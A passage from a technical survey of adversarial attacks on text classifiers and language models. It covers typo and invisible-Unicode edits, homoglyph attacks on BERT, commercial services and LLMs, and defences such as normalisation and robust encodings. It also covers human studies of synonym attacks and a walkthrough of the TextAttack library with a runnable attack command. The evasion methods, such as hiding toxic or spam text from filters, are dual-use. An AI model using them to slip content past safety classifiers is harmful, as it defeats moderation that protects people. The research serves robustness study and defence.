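| Amazon AWS | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% | 20.8% |

Against Amazon's service, the attack changed 1.2% of the words, or two or three in an average review. DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words in every case.

Pruthi and colleagues showed that a single typo can change the label a model gives a text. Their attack swaps, drops or adds a letter, or replaces one with its neighbour on the keyboard. It edits only the inside of a word, because people can usually read a word whose inner letters are jumbled, and it skips stop words and words shorter than four letters. It tries permitted edits until one changes the label. BERT's accuracy on sentences from film reviews fell from 90.3% to 45.8% with one edit and to 24.6% with two, well below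 the 50% expected from guessing.

In these experiments, models that read pieces of words or individual letters were more vulnerable to misspellings than a model that reads whole words, even though most of a misspelt word survives. One edit lowered the accuracy of a word-level LSTM by 21 percentage points, a character-level LSTM by 38 and BERT by 45. The word-level model treats nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, so the attacker has only one option, while each misspelling gives the other two models a different input and the attacker can pick the most damaging. For the same reason, adding a letter harmed BERT more than swapping two neighbouring letters, since there are many more possible additions than swaps.

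### Changes that a reader can hardly see

In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) replaced letters with characters that resemble them, as internet users do when they write "n00b" for "noob". Their program, VIPER, gives every character in a text the same probability of being replaced. It doesn't query the model it attacks or look for the important words, so its results measure the effect of random visual changes.

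The losses varied widely by task. When VIPER replaced 40% of the characters, programs that label parts of speech scored less than 60% of their usual result, and a program that groups words into phrases lost up to 82%. Classifiers of toxic comments lost the least, with a 30% drop only when VIPER replaced 90% of the characters. But even with 10% replaced, about a quarter of toxic comments received a lower toxicity score. More than half of these comments had a changed letter in one of 20 common offensive words, so an attacker who targeted such words would probably do better.

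Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, went further and looked for changes that leave no visible trace. Their attacks exploit the gap between the sequence of character codes that a computer stores and the text that appears on the screen. They use four kinds of edit:

- **Homoglyphs** are different characters with the same shape. The Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" look identical in most fonts but have different codes.
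- **Invisible characters** take up a place in the stored text but display nothing.
- **Reordering characters** exist so that right-to-left scripts display properly. An attacker can use them to store letters in one order and display them in another.
- **Deletion characters**, such as backspace, remove a neighbouring character from the display while leaving it in the stored text.

All four break tokenization. The altered words become unknown tokens or the wrong word pieces, as *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains. That paper used the attack to hide evidence from systems that check factual claims, and the search often changed names and main verbs, which matter most to a claim.

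The attack chooses where to make the edits using differential evolution, a search that keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones from the differences between them. It needs only the model's outputs. TextAttack includes a version that uses 32 candidates and 10 generations by default. It has no constraints on meaning or grammar, presumably because the displayed text isn't supposed to change.

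Boucher and colleagues report that three such edits are enough to make most models "functionally broken". The attacks worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google and on open-source models published by Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face. A human moderator could notice typos but can't see these edits.

### Measuring whether two texts look alike

Levenshtein distance counts edits but ignores what they look like. Replacing "o" with a zero counts as one edit, and so does replacing it with "x". Swapping the Latin "a" for the Cyrillic one also counts as one edit, although readers can't see the difference.

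Eger and colleagues tried to measure appearance directly by drawing each character as a 24-by-24-pixel picture and treating the 576 brightness values as a vector, so that characters with similar pictures had similar vectors. This works poorly when the same shape appears at another size or position. Readers recognise a small raised "s" as an "s", but its dark pixels fall in different places from those of a full-sized "s". *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (2020) makes the same criticism and notes that many of the nearest neighbours of "Q" under this measure don't look like a "Q".

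The pixel measure can also turn one letter into another, such as "h" into "b". Eger and colleagues therefore tried two other sources of look-alikes. The first was the official Unicode names, in which "à", for example, is a small Latin "a" with a grave accent. The second was a hand-picked list with one accented version of each letter.

Sentence encoders, which many meaning-preserving attacks use as a filter, can't measure how similar two texts look. Like the victim model, an encoder receives character codes or tokens, not the shapes on the screen. If a perfect look-alike and an unreadable jumble both become the "unknown" marker, the encoder must give them the same score. Eger and colleagues trained a language model with a learned vector for each of 30,000 characters and found that the vectors held almost no visual information. The nearest neighbours of "e" were mostly unrelated characters,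 many of them Chinese or Japanese.

TextBugger requires a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.8. This is a reasonable check for its synonym swaps, but a high score for its character edits may mean only that most of the other words are unchanged.

Eger and colleagues gave altered sentences to six people and asked them to type out the originals. Even with 80% of the characters changed, the readers recovered at least 93% of the characters. When the changes were hand-picked accents, they typed 75% of the sentences perfectly, about the same as the 72.5% for unaltered text. People found the accented text much easier to read than text with look-alikes chosen by Unicode name, but both kinds of change lowered the models' performance by almost the same amount.

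Other tests asked readers for the label instead. Pruthi and colleagues found that 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones. In a larger study of TextBugger, nearly 300 paid readers gave the original label to 94.9% of altered texts and the correct label to 95.5% of unaltered ones. They also marked anything suspicious, but caught only 30% of the edits. They found inserted spaces most easily and seldom noticed a "1" in place of an "l". On this evidence, character edits preserve the label well, at least when there are few of them.

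### Cleaning the input

Since these attacks leave the intended words recognisable, a program can try to restore them before the text reaches the classifier. This needs no adversarial training, and the same program can work with many classifiers.

The simplest form is Unicode normalisation, which converts different encodings of a character into one standard form. It can turn a raised or extra-wide letter into an ordinary one, and separate an accent from its letter so that a program can drop the accent. But it doesn't change a Cyrillic "a", which is a different letter from the Latin one, so catching that swap takes a table of look-alikes. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which tests GPT models on source code containing the four kinds of hidden edit, describes two such tables from the Unicode Consortium. One contains characters meant to share a shape, and the other contains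 characters that people often confuse.

The program must also delete invisible and control characters. Deleting them all would damage legitimate text, since right-to-left scripts need some control characters and some scripts use invisible ones to keep letters from joining. A filter for English can therefore be much stricter than one that handles many languages.

Eger and colleagues tested a simple rule of this sort, which replaces every non-standard character with the standard one that looks most like it. The rule brought performance almost back to normal against the hand-picked accents, however many letters had changed. It slightly lowered accuracy on clean text, where it corrupted the occasional foreign word. It helped less against the more varied look-alikes, some of which it turned into the wrong letter.

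Typos contain only ordinary characters, so undoing them takes a spelling corrector. As the table of commercial services shows, Microsoft's spelling checker cut TextBugger's success on IMDB reviews to between 21% and 32%. The test favoured the checker, because the texts were made to fool the services without it. An attacker who knew about the checker could choose edits that survive correction, such as synonym swaps. The checker reversed fewer than 10% of these, because a synonym isn't a spelling mistake.

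Pruthi and colleagues built a corrector for the purpose. It describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between, then uses the surrounding words to predict which word the writer meant. They tested it with the attacker choosing typos against the corrector and BERT together:

| Defence for BERT | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with one typo | Accuracy with two typos |
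|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Random typos in the training data | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline, an open-source spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recognition | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Adversarial training barely helped. The models did well on the typos in their training data but failed on misspellings of new words. The corrector raised scores by 29 points on text with one typo and lowered them by 2 points on clean text.

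The corrector represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and its inner letters in any order. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore have the same representation, and accuracy under swaps stayed at 88.3%. Adding or dropping a letter does change the representation.

The most accurate corrector wasn't the most robust. The corrector in the table replaces any word it doesn't recognise with "a", which carries no sentiment. Another version falls back on a second model trained on more text. It got fewer words wrong, 6.9% against 10.6%, but sentiment accuracy with one typo was slightly lower, at 73.0%. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, the share of distinct outputs that an attacker can get from the corrector by varying the typo. When a wrong guess depends on the exact misspelling, an attacker can try different typos to find one that changes the classification, but unrecognised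 typos all produce the same output if the corrector replaces them with "a".

### Robust encodings

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) let the attacker put a typo in every word, which gives the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" more than 431 million possible versions. Averaged over six tasks, these attacks reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.2% to 6.6%, and a typo corrector like the one Pruthi and colleagues built raised it only to 35.3%.

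Their alternative sorts the 100,000 most frequent English words into groups and replaces each word with the most frequent member of its group, without trying to recover the original word. For example, the typo "aet" could come from "at" or "abet". If these are in different groups, an attacker can write "aet" for "abet" and move the word into the group of "at". Putting both in the same group prevents this, but then the classifier can no longer distinguish them.

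Jones and colleagues call the first property stability, meaning that a word's typos all lead to the same code, and the second fidelity, meaning that different words keep different codes. They choose the groups to maximise a weighted sum:

Φ = γ · Fidelity + (1 − γ) · Stability

With γ = 0, any two words that share a typo are in the same group, and so are words linked by a chain of shared typos. With γ = 1, every word has its own group, but the system still gives some protection because it treats each typo as the most frequent word it could have come from. The paper uses γ = 0.3.

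The grouping leaves most sentences with so few possible codes, usually fewer than nine, that a computer can test them all. Accuracy under the worst possible combination of typos was 71.3%. Testing every code provides a form of certified robustness, a proof that no change within a defined set can alter the prediction. The figures for BERT-Attack and TextFooler cover only the attacks that were run.

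With this defense, accuracy on clean text fell by 10.1 points to 76.1%. The loss was 11 points on film reviews but more than 15 on MNLI, an entailment task like SNLI, where the exact words matter more. The guarantee also covers only one typo per word, and only if the first and last letters stay in place. It doesn't cover a space in the middle of a word or a Cyrillic first letter.

### Reading text as an image

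A model that reads text as a picture would, in principle, get the same visual information as a person. Eger and colleagues tried a modest version of this by replacing the models' learned character vectors with their 24-by-24 pictures of characters. This helped a lot with working out a word's pronunciation but made the labelling of nouns and verbs slightly worse. When half the characters were replaced, combining the pictures with training on visually altered text raised the labelling score by about 20 points, compared with 12 for the training alone. Performance under heavy attack was still well below normal.

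Giving a model a picture of each character doesn't protect it against characters that reorder or delete others, because the model still receives the characters as stored. A picture of the whole line would solve this, since it would show the text as the computer displays it. Typos would remain, because they are part of the picture.

### Are current models still affected?

Look-alike characters can fool classifiers built on older models. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) replaced 20% of the characters in machine-written texts with look-alikes, and the share of those texts that a RoBERTa-based detector caught fell from 100% to 59%.

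Large language models have an advantage over such classifiers because many of their tokenizers break an unfamiliar character into bytes instead of replacing it with an "unknown" marker, so the model can learn what the character stands for. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that most popular models read many look-alikes as the original characters. They still miss some. For example, Google's Gemini failed to identify a version of the digit 7 that people read easily.

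The paper's method is to ask a model about look-alike characters one at a time and keep those it doesn't recognise. This shows that the model misses some look-alikes, but not how common they are. A model that can't identify an isolated character may still work it out from the rest of the word. A digit in a maths problem is a better target because the surrounding text often gives no clue to which digit is meant.

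## Do the altered texts really keep their meaning?

Papers that introduce a synonym attack usually report that people found the altered texts close to the originals. Jin and colleagues asked judges to score each text altered by TextFooler as similar to its original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI pairs. Alzantot and colleagues reported that readers classified their genetic attack's examples correctly and found them similar to the originals. These evaluations were small. According to Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy's *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), the genetic attack was evaluated by 20 participants, BERT-Attack by three and TextFooler by two. The attacks did much worse when later researchers asked more people a more direct question.

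### Testing two attacks again

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested TextFooler and the genetic attack. The paper lists four requirements an altered text may have to meet, depending on the attacker's purpose: it keeps the meaning, adds no grammatical errors, changes few characters, and doesn't look altered. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" changes the meaning. Replacing "Shall I" with "Am I gonna" keeps the meaning and the grammar but would make a reader suspicious.

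Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on three sets of reviews and the genetic attack against an LSTM on IMDB. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings of each. Raters saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The pass mark was 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

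The wording of the question probably explains part of the gap between these scores and the earlier ones. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. In one of TextFooler's examples, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

According to LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, 38% of the alterations introduced errors. Some were errors that people hardly ever make, such as wrong verb forms after "to" ("want to knew"), which rose from 2 in the original texts to 123 in the altered ones. People shown a mix of original and altered film-review sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

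Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity thresholds that match human judgement. They asked people whether swapping one word for another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, compared the answers with the two words' cosine similarity in the counter-fitted embedding, and settled on a minimum of 0.9. They give TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, though Jin and colleagues' paper gives it as 0.7. They then generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, raters on average agreed that the meaning survived.

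TFAdjusted is TextFooler with these two thresholds and LanguageTool added. The results below are for attacks on BERT:

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
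| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Attack success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the word threshold. Without that threshold, success rose again to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check raised it by less than two points.

The experiments also showed that TextFooler's published success rates were higher than the genetic attack's because its rules were looser. Under the same rules, the genetic attack succeeded slightly more often, 95.0% against 91.1% on MR, although it needed over 40 times as many queries.

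Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. But the thresholds may exaggerate this robustness. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) object in *BERT is Robust!* that a cut-off at which the average swap is acceptable also excludes many acceptable swaps with lower scores. So TFAdjusted may fail on some texts because it has too few words to choose from.

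### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

Hauser and colleagues showed raters individual word swaps with a few words of context. The raters at least somewhat agreed that the meaning survived in 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every swap in a successful attack would be acceptable:

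P(valid attack) ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of single swaps that people accept. With q at 24%, an attack that changes three words has a 0.24³, or 1.4%, chance of being valid. By this estimate, between 96% and 99% of successful attacks did not preserve the meaning. The formula assumes that swaps are independent. Hauser and colleagues admit this is untrue, but they think the error makes the attacks look better than they are.

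Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people to label whole texts as positive or negative. The texts came from nine attacks in TextAttack, run on three sets of reviews. People gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals, so the alterations account for about 17 points of error. The attacks differed widely:

| Attack | Correct label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) | Readers saw new grammar errors |
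|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 29.0% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 16.4% |
| Particle swarm with HowNet | 63.5% | 1.99 | 39.1% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 55.4% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 48.0% |
| Faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2% | 2.67 | 34.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 50.5% |

With two possible labels, 55.4% is little better than guessing. CLARE introduced the fewest visible grammar errors but preserved meaning as poorly as BAE.

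Readers gave texts altered by TextFooler the same label as the originals in about 86% of cases, but Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks keep the meaning. These results are compatible because a complaint about a film's plot can be altered into nonsense and still be a negative review. For adversarial training, keeping the label matters more than keeping the meaning, because the model learns from the label.

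People also suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words and balanced them by the share of words changed, so the results could differ for an attack's normal output.

The most dramatic figure on validity, from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), is much too high, though a large share of the altered texts were still bad examples. The paper attacked models on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, and filtered the results to build a test set. Its summary says that around 90% of the examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators. But its breakdown shows that automatic filters removed 60% to 80% for changing too many words or failing to fool other models. Of the remaining examples, 30% to 40% were removed because annotators disagreed, and 20% to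 30% because the label had changed.

The problem persists in recent attacks. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges found that 7% of the attack's samples preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The automatic scores had not shown this. Almost all the judged samples came from attacks on a model that had already had adversarial training, so the attack may have needed more drastic changes to succeed.

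*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) had a better result. Given a summary of the event each deceptive statement was based on, 244 people rated how realistic the statements were, and the modified ones seemed as realistic as the originals. This is a looser test than asking whether two texts mean the same, since many different statements can fit one summary.

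### Why the automatic checks fail

Counter-fitting largely stops word vectors from placing opposites close together, but other unsuitable substitutes can still be close. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) measured how well similarity in a counter-fitted embedding separates synonyms in the right sense from other substitutes, where a score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The score was 0.98 for antonyms, but only 0.63 for synonyms in the wrong sense and 0.43 for other forms of the same word.

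The last figure is below 0.5 because "films" is usually closer to "film" than a real synonym is. Raising the threshold therefore removes real synonyms and keeps changes of tense or number, which are often ungrammatical. In one successful attack, TFAdjusted changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films".

Synonyms taken from a dictionary can also have the wrong sense. WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for "recommend" in the sense of praising something, and "urge" in the sense of pushing for it, but only "commend" fits a film review. Chiang and Lee found that when PWWS replaced 26,600 words in news reports, about 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense and 75% were synonyms in the wrong sense. These shares are approximate because a program determined the senses.

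The similarity scores from sentence encoders, which are meant to catch such mistakes, barely change when a single word does. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per text with random common words, and the similarity still stayed roughly above 0.80. Attacks often set their minimum at 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Chiang and Lee explain that most encoders never learn to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes attacks on the similarity checks themselves. These attacks search for changes that alter the meaning but still pass the checks.

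Grammar checkers also miss errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.4 verbs per text into the wrong form, LanguageTool reported only about one error. So even though TFAdjusted's texts contain no errors that LanguageTool can detect, they may contain others.

An example in TextAttack's documentation shows that a substitution can pass a similarity check without keeping the sentence's meaning. Morris and colleagues use the library to alter the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand", requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 for each substitution. One result replaces "understand" with "comprehend", which keeps the meaning. Another replaces "cannot" with "significant", which makes the sentence ungrammatical and removes the first "not".

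### Language models as judges

Some recent studies use a large language model to judge the altered texts, since it can process the whole text instead of comparing vectors. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o correctly labelled 91.5% of the original film reviews, but between 60.6% and 66.2% of the texts altered by five attacks that see only the victim model's label. Either the attacks changed the correct label in many cases, or some of the texts fooled GPT-4o as well, and a person would have to read them to tell which.

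A judge may also approve a text because almost nothing in it has changed. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording text, therefore pairs a Llama model's verdict with edit distance, which measures how much the wording has changed. A high rate of "same meaning" verdicts is a good result only if the wording has really changed.

Another approach is to check whether people can still answer correctly from the altered text. If they can, the example is a fair test of the model, whatever its similarity score. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), a study of reading comprehension, two annotators answered each question from the altered passage, and a third settled disagreements.

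### What a changed label does to training

Morris and colleagues give an example in which a positive review says that a director "uncovers a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue". TextFooler changed "powerful" to "pompous" and "intrigue" to "plots", and BERT's prediction changed to negative. Many readers would also judge the new sentence to be negative. Adversarial training would nevertheless add it to the training data as a positive review, teaching the model that "pompous" is praise. TextAttack's augmentation tool also copies labels without checking that they still apply.

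Wrong labels also distort the test. Suppose an attack produces 100 altered reviews, 20 of which have really changed from positive to negative. A model that classifies all 100 correctly changes its answer on those 20, so the attack's success rate is 20%. A model that has learnt to ignore the altered words keeps the old label every time, so the attack's success rate is 0% and the model appears more robust, even though it misclassifies those 20 reviews.

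This makes some strong results hard to interpret. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on text with words randomly swapped for others with a similarity above 0.5, then had it combine its predictions for eight randomly altered versions of each input. On news reports, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% with the training alone and to 3.9% with both steps, while clean accuracy stayed at about 94%. They see this as evidence that the attacks rely on unusual text that a model can easily learn to handle. But they consider most such swaps invalid, so the defended model may sometimes be ignoring a real change in meaning.

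Training on examples that preserve meaning better does not necessarily make a model more robust. Morris and colleagues added either 7,382 examples from TextFooler or 825 from TFAdjusted to the MR training set. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered clean accuracy and TFAdjusted's slightly raised it, but neither set made BERT significantly more robust. Because the sets differ so much in size, it is hard to isolate the effect of example quality. Training on substitutes from masked language models can also reduce clean accuracy, plausibly because some substitutes change a text's correct label.

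Flaws that don't change the correct label matter less. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) accepts misspellings and bad grammar in examples meant for training, but says an example defeats its purpose if altering the text also changes the correct output.

### When the attacker doesn't need the same meaning

Strict similarity rules can also hide real dangers. A spammer doesn't care whether a reworded advert means exactly the same as the original, as long as it passes the filter and the reader knows what is for sale. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports finding no real-world case in which an attacker needed the altered version to be indistinguishable from the original. Morris and colleagues mention that people who download an illegally shared PDF know someone has altered it to get it past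 a filter, and don't mind.

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that security research should use real security tasks and start from attackers' goals. By that standard, TFAdjusted's success rates of 5% to 15% may greatly understate the risk from an attacker who can accept a clumsy message.

An attacker who sends spam or posts on social media might not use synonyms at all. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) calls synonym attacks implausible in these settings, because the attacker would need to know how the model works or have free access to its predictions. Simple misspellings are easier, and the reader only has to be able to decipher them.

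Dyrmishi and colleagues note that a phishing email with awkward vocabulary may pass the filter and still fail to fool its target, and that hate speech has little effect if nobody recognises it as hateful. But a clumsy spam message is still spam, so it can be a useful, correctly labelled example for training a spam filter, even if raters would say that its meaning has changed.

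## What does TextAttack supply, and how is it used?

TextAttack is an open-source Python library that rebuilds published attacks from interchangeable parts, so that researchers can run them all on the same models and texts. When Morris and colleagues introduced it in 2020, each attack had its own code, if its inventors had released any, and researchers tested their attacks on different models and samples of text. Researchers comparing a new attack with an old one often had to reprogram the old one from a paper that left out small details.

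Attacks on text have much in common. For example, TextFooler and the genetic attack both take substitutes from a counter-fitted embedding, and TextFooler and BAE both rank words by deleting them. TextAttack therefore does not keep each attack in a separate module, unlike CleverHans, an earlier library for attacks on image models.

### The four parts of an attack

Every attack in the library combines a goal function, a transformation, a list of constraints and a search method. TextAttack's documentation defines each part by what it takes in and what it returns:

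- **Goal function:** takes a text, scores it using the victim model's output, and returns the score along with whether the attack has succeeded. If any wrong label will do, the score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct label.
- **Transformation:** takes a text and returns a list of altered versions, good or bad.
- **Constraint:** takes the current text and the altered versions, and returns true or false for each version.
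- **Search method:** takes the goal function's result for the original text and returns the result for the final version. Along the way it repeatedly fetches altered versions that satisfy every constraint, until one succeeds or none are left.

TextFooler's attack on "Perfect performance by the actor" shows how the parts work together. The rejected candidates and their scores are illustrative.

1. The goal function sends the sentence to the classifier, which is 99% confident that it is positive. The score is therefore 0.01.
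2. The search method deletes words one at a time and gets a score for what remains. Deleting "Perfect" raises the score the most, so the attack starts there. One of the constraints protects stop words such as "by" and "the".
3. The transformation looks up the 50 nearest words to "Perfect" in the embedding and puts each one into the sentence. They include "ideal", "perfection" and "spotless".
4. The constraints check each version. "Perfection" fails because it is a noun. The sentence encoder rejects nothing, because the recipe skips that check for texts shorter than 15 words.
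5. The goal function scores the remaining versions. "Ideal" raises the score to 0.20, but "Spotless" makes the classifier completely confident that the sentence is negative. The attack has succeeded, and the search method returns this version.

### Recipes for published attacks

A recipe is a published attack rebuilt from these parts. The table below lists eight recipes. "Ranked greedy" means the search ranks the words by importance once, then changes them in that order. Nearly all recipes also leave stop words unchanged and modify each word at most once, so the table omits these two constraints.

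| Recipe | Goal function | Transformation | Other constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `textfooler` | Any wrong label | Neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Ranked greedy |
| `pwws` | Any wrong label | WordNet synonyms | None | Ranked greedy |
| `pso` | Any wrong label | HowNet substitutes | None on similarity | Particle swarm |
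| `bae` | Any wrong label | BERT's guesses for a hidden word | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Ranked greedy |
| `hotflip` | Any wrong label | Word swaps chosen by gradient | Word similarity, part of speech, at most two words | Beam search |
| `deepwordbug` | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | Character edits | Levenshtein distance of at most 30 | Ranked greedy |
| `seq2sick` | No output word in common with the original output | Neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding | Levenshtein distance of at most 30 | Ranked greedy |
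| `morpheus` | Lowest possible BLEU score | Other forms of the same word | None | Greedy |

BLEU measures how much a machine translation overlaps with a reference translation. Seq2Sick and Morpheus target models that produce text, and the other six target classifiers.

Recipes can differ from the attacks they are named after. The `bae` recipe only replaces words, but the original attack could also insert them. The `bert-attack` recipe now tries 8 substitutes per word by default instead of the paper's 48, because trying 48 takes too long, according to TextAttack's notes on the recipe. The 2020 version of `textfooler` lets a verb replace a noun and sets the minimum word similarity at 0.5 instead of the paper's 0.7.

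Morris and colleagues compared their results with the published ones for five attacks. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on MR was 88.7%, close to the published 86.7%. BAE succeeded against an LSTM on 88.8% of IMDB reviews, compared with the published 73.2%. Morris and colleagues attribute this difference to their LSTM's use of ordinary word vectors, since the LSTM in the original BAE experiments used counter-fitted ones. The genetic attack succeeded on 73.0% of IMDB reviews, compared with the published 97.0%, because they used a faster version with stricter language checks. This version changed 4.0% of the words, compared with 14.7% in the original. They tested each attack on only 100 IMDB reviews because some attacks would have taken more than four days on 1,000.

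Results can also depend on the library version. According to TextAttack's *Releases*, version 0.2.15 fixed an error that made average query counts too low, and another that put masked language models' least likely words first. Later versions corrected the PWWS recipe and made the faster genetic attack match its paper. A study that reports "TextFooler, run in TextAttack" should therefore give the version number and any changed settings.

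### Building an attack with one command

A user can run a recipe by name or put together a new attack. This command adapts an example that Morris and colleagues provide with the library:

```
textattack attack --model lstm-mr --num-examples 100 \
  --goal-function untargeted-classification \
  --transformation word-swap-embedding \
  --constraints repeat stopword part-of-speech \
      embedding^min_cos_sim=0.9 \
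      max-words-perturbed^max_num_words=2 \
  --search-method beam-search^beam_width=4
```

The arguments have these effects:

- `--model lstm-mr` selects an LSTM that comes with the library, already trained on MR film reviews. The library loads the matching dataset automatically.
- `--num-examples 100` attacks 100 reviews.
- `--goal-function untargeted-classification` counts any wrong label as a success.
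- `--transformation word-swap-embedding` replaces words with their neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding.
- `--constraints` lists the rules. `repeat` prevents the attack from changing the same word twice, `stopword` protects stop words, and `part-of-speech` requires the new word to have the same part of speech as the old one. The last two rules set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the words and allow at most two changed words per review.
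- `--search-method beam-search^beam_width=4` keeps the four best versions at each step.

A caret introduces a setting for the part before it. The original example used a minimum similarity of 0.8. This one uses 0.9, the threshold from the human ratings that Morris and colleagues collected in their study of TextFooler and the genetic attack.

Replacing everything from `--goal-function` onwards with `--recipe textfooler` would run TextFooler on the same 100 reviews. The library can print the results or save them to a file, and the `--interactive` option lets a user type in a text to attack.

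### Turning it into an attack on translation

The command above works only on classifiers because its goal function requires a label. To attack a translation model, the user has to supply a goal function that scores translations. The transformation, constraints and search method can stay the same because they use only the input text and a score.

Morris and colleagues describe turning TextFooler into an attack on translation by giving it a goal function that requires every word of the output to change, while keeping its other parts. Seq2Sick has the same goal. A user can run Seq2Sick on T5, a model that turns one text into another, with `--model t5-en-de --recipe seq2sick`, where `en-de` means English to German.

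The goal function also determines what the attack compares the new translation with. Seq2Sick uses the model's own translation of the unaltered sentence, so it measures how much the output changes, even if the original translation was bad. Morpheus uses a reference translation that the user supplies. In TextAttack's example, the user provides "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and its correct German translation. Morpheus then changes the forms of English words, for instance from singular to plural, to lower the BLEU score against that reference.

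Neither goal function checks whether the altered English sentence still means the same thing. If "dog" becomes "dogs", a correct German translation should also change.

### Handling texts and models

TextAttack stores each input as an `AttackedText` object, which keeps the original text along with its words. Many earlier attack programs discarded the original text after splitting it into tokens, and then edited the tokens. This could damage capitalization and punctuation, or replace part of a word with a whole word, turning "aren't" into "aren'too". `AttackedText` also provides common operations, such as finding a word's part of speech, so every attack does them the same way.

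Entailment tasks have two texts per input, a premise and a hypothesis. In a second paper, on the library's design, Morris and colleagues explain that `AttackedText` joins the two with a space for the transformations and constraints, then separates them for the model. A constraint can limit the attack to one of the texts, and TextFooler's recipe uses this to change only the hypothesis.

The developers first had the library detect the format each victim model needed automatically, but they kept finding special cases. They replaced this with model wrappers, short pieces of code that take a list of strings and return the model's predictions. With a suitable wrapper, an attack can run on a model from any machine learning framework. In October 2020, the library came with 82 trained models, including LSTMs and BERT models, covering all nine tasks in the GLUE collection.

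The library saves time by caching: it stores the model's output for each text and reuses it if the search returns to that text. On SST-2 sentences, the genetic attack requested an average of 1,029 outputs from BERT per sentence, of which 736 were already in the cache. Particle swarm optimisation requested an average of 3,745, of which 3,080 were in the cache. The library also stores whether each text passed the constraints. Caching made the genetic attack five times faster. On a computer with several graphics processors, the `--parallel` option speeds up attacks further by giving each processor its own texts to attack.

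### Augmentation, training and prompts

TextAttack can also alter texts without attacking a model. An augmenter combines a transformation with constraints and returns altered copies of a text with the original label. It has no goal function, so it doesn't check whether the copies would fool a model. The built-in augmenters use methods such as WordNet, the counter-fitted embedding, character edits, masked language models and back-translation. One example command makes two copies of each text, with 10% of the words changed in each copy.

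Augmentation takes little compute because it needs no queries to a victim model. Morris and colleagues tried it on a small network for film reviews and found that it helped most when there were very few training texts. Some of its output is poor, such as "the finish bloodline" for "the finish line" in their examples.

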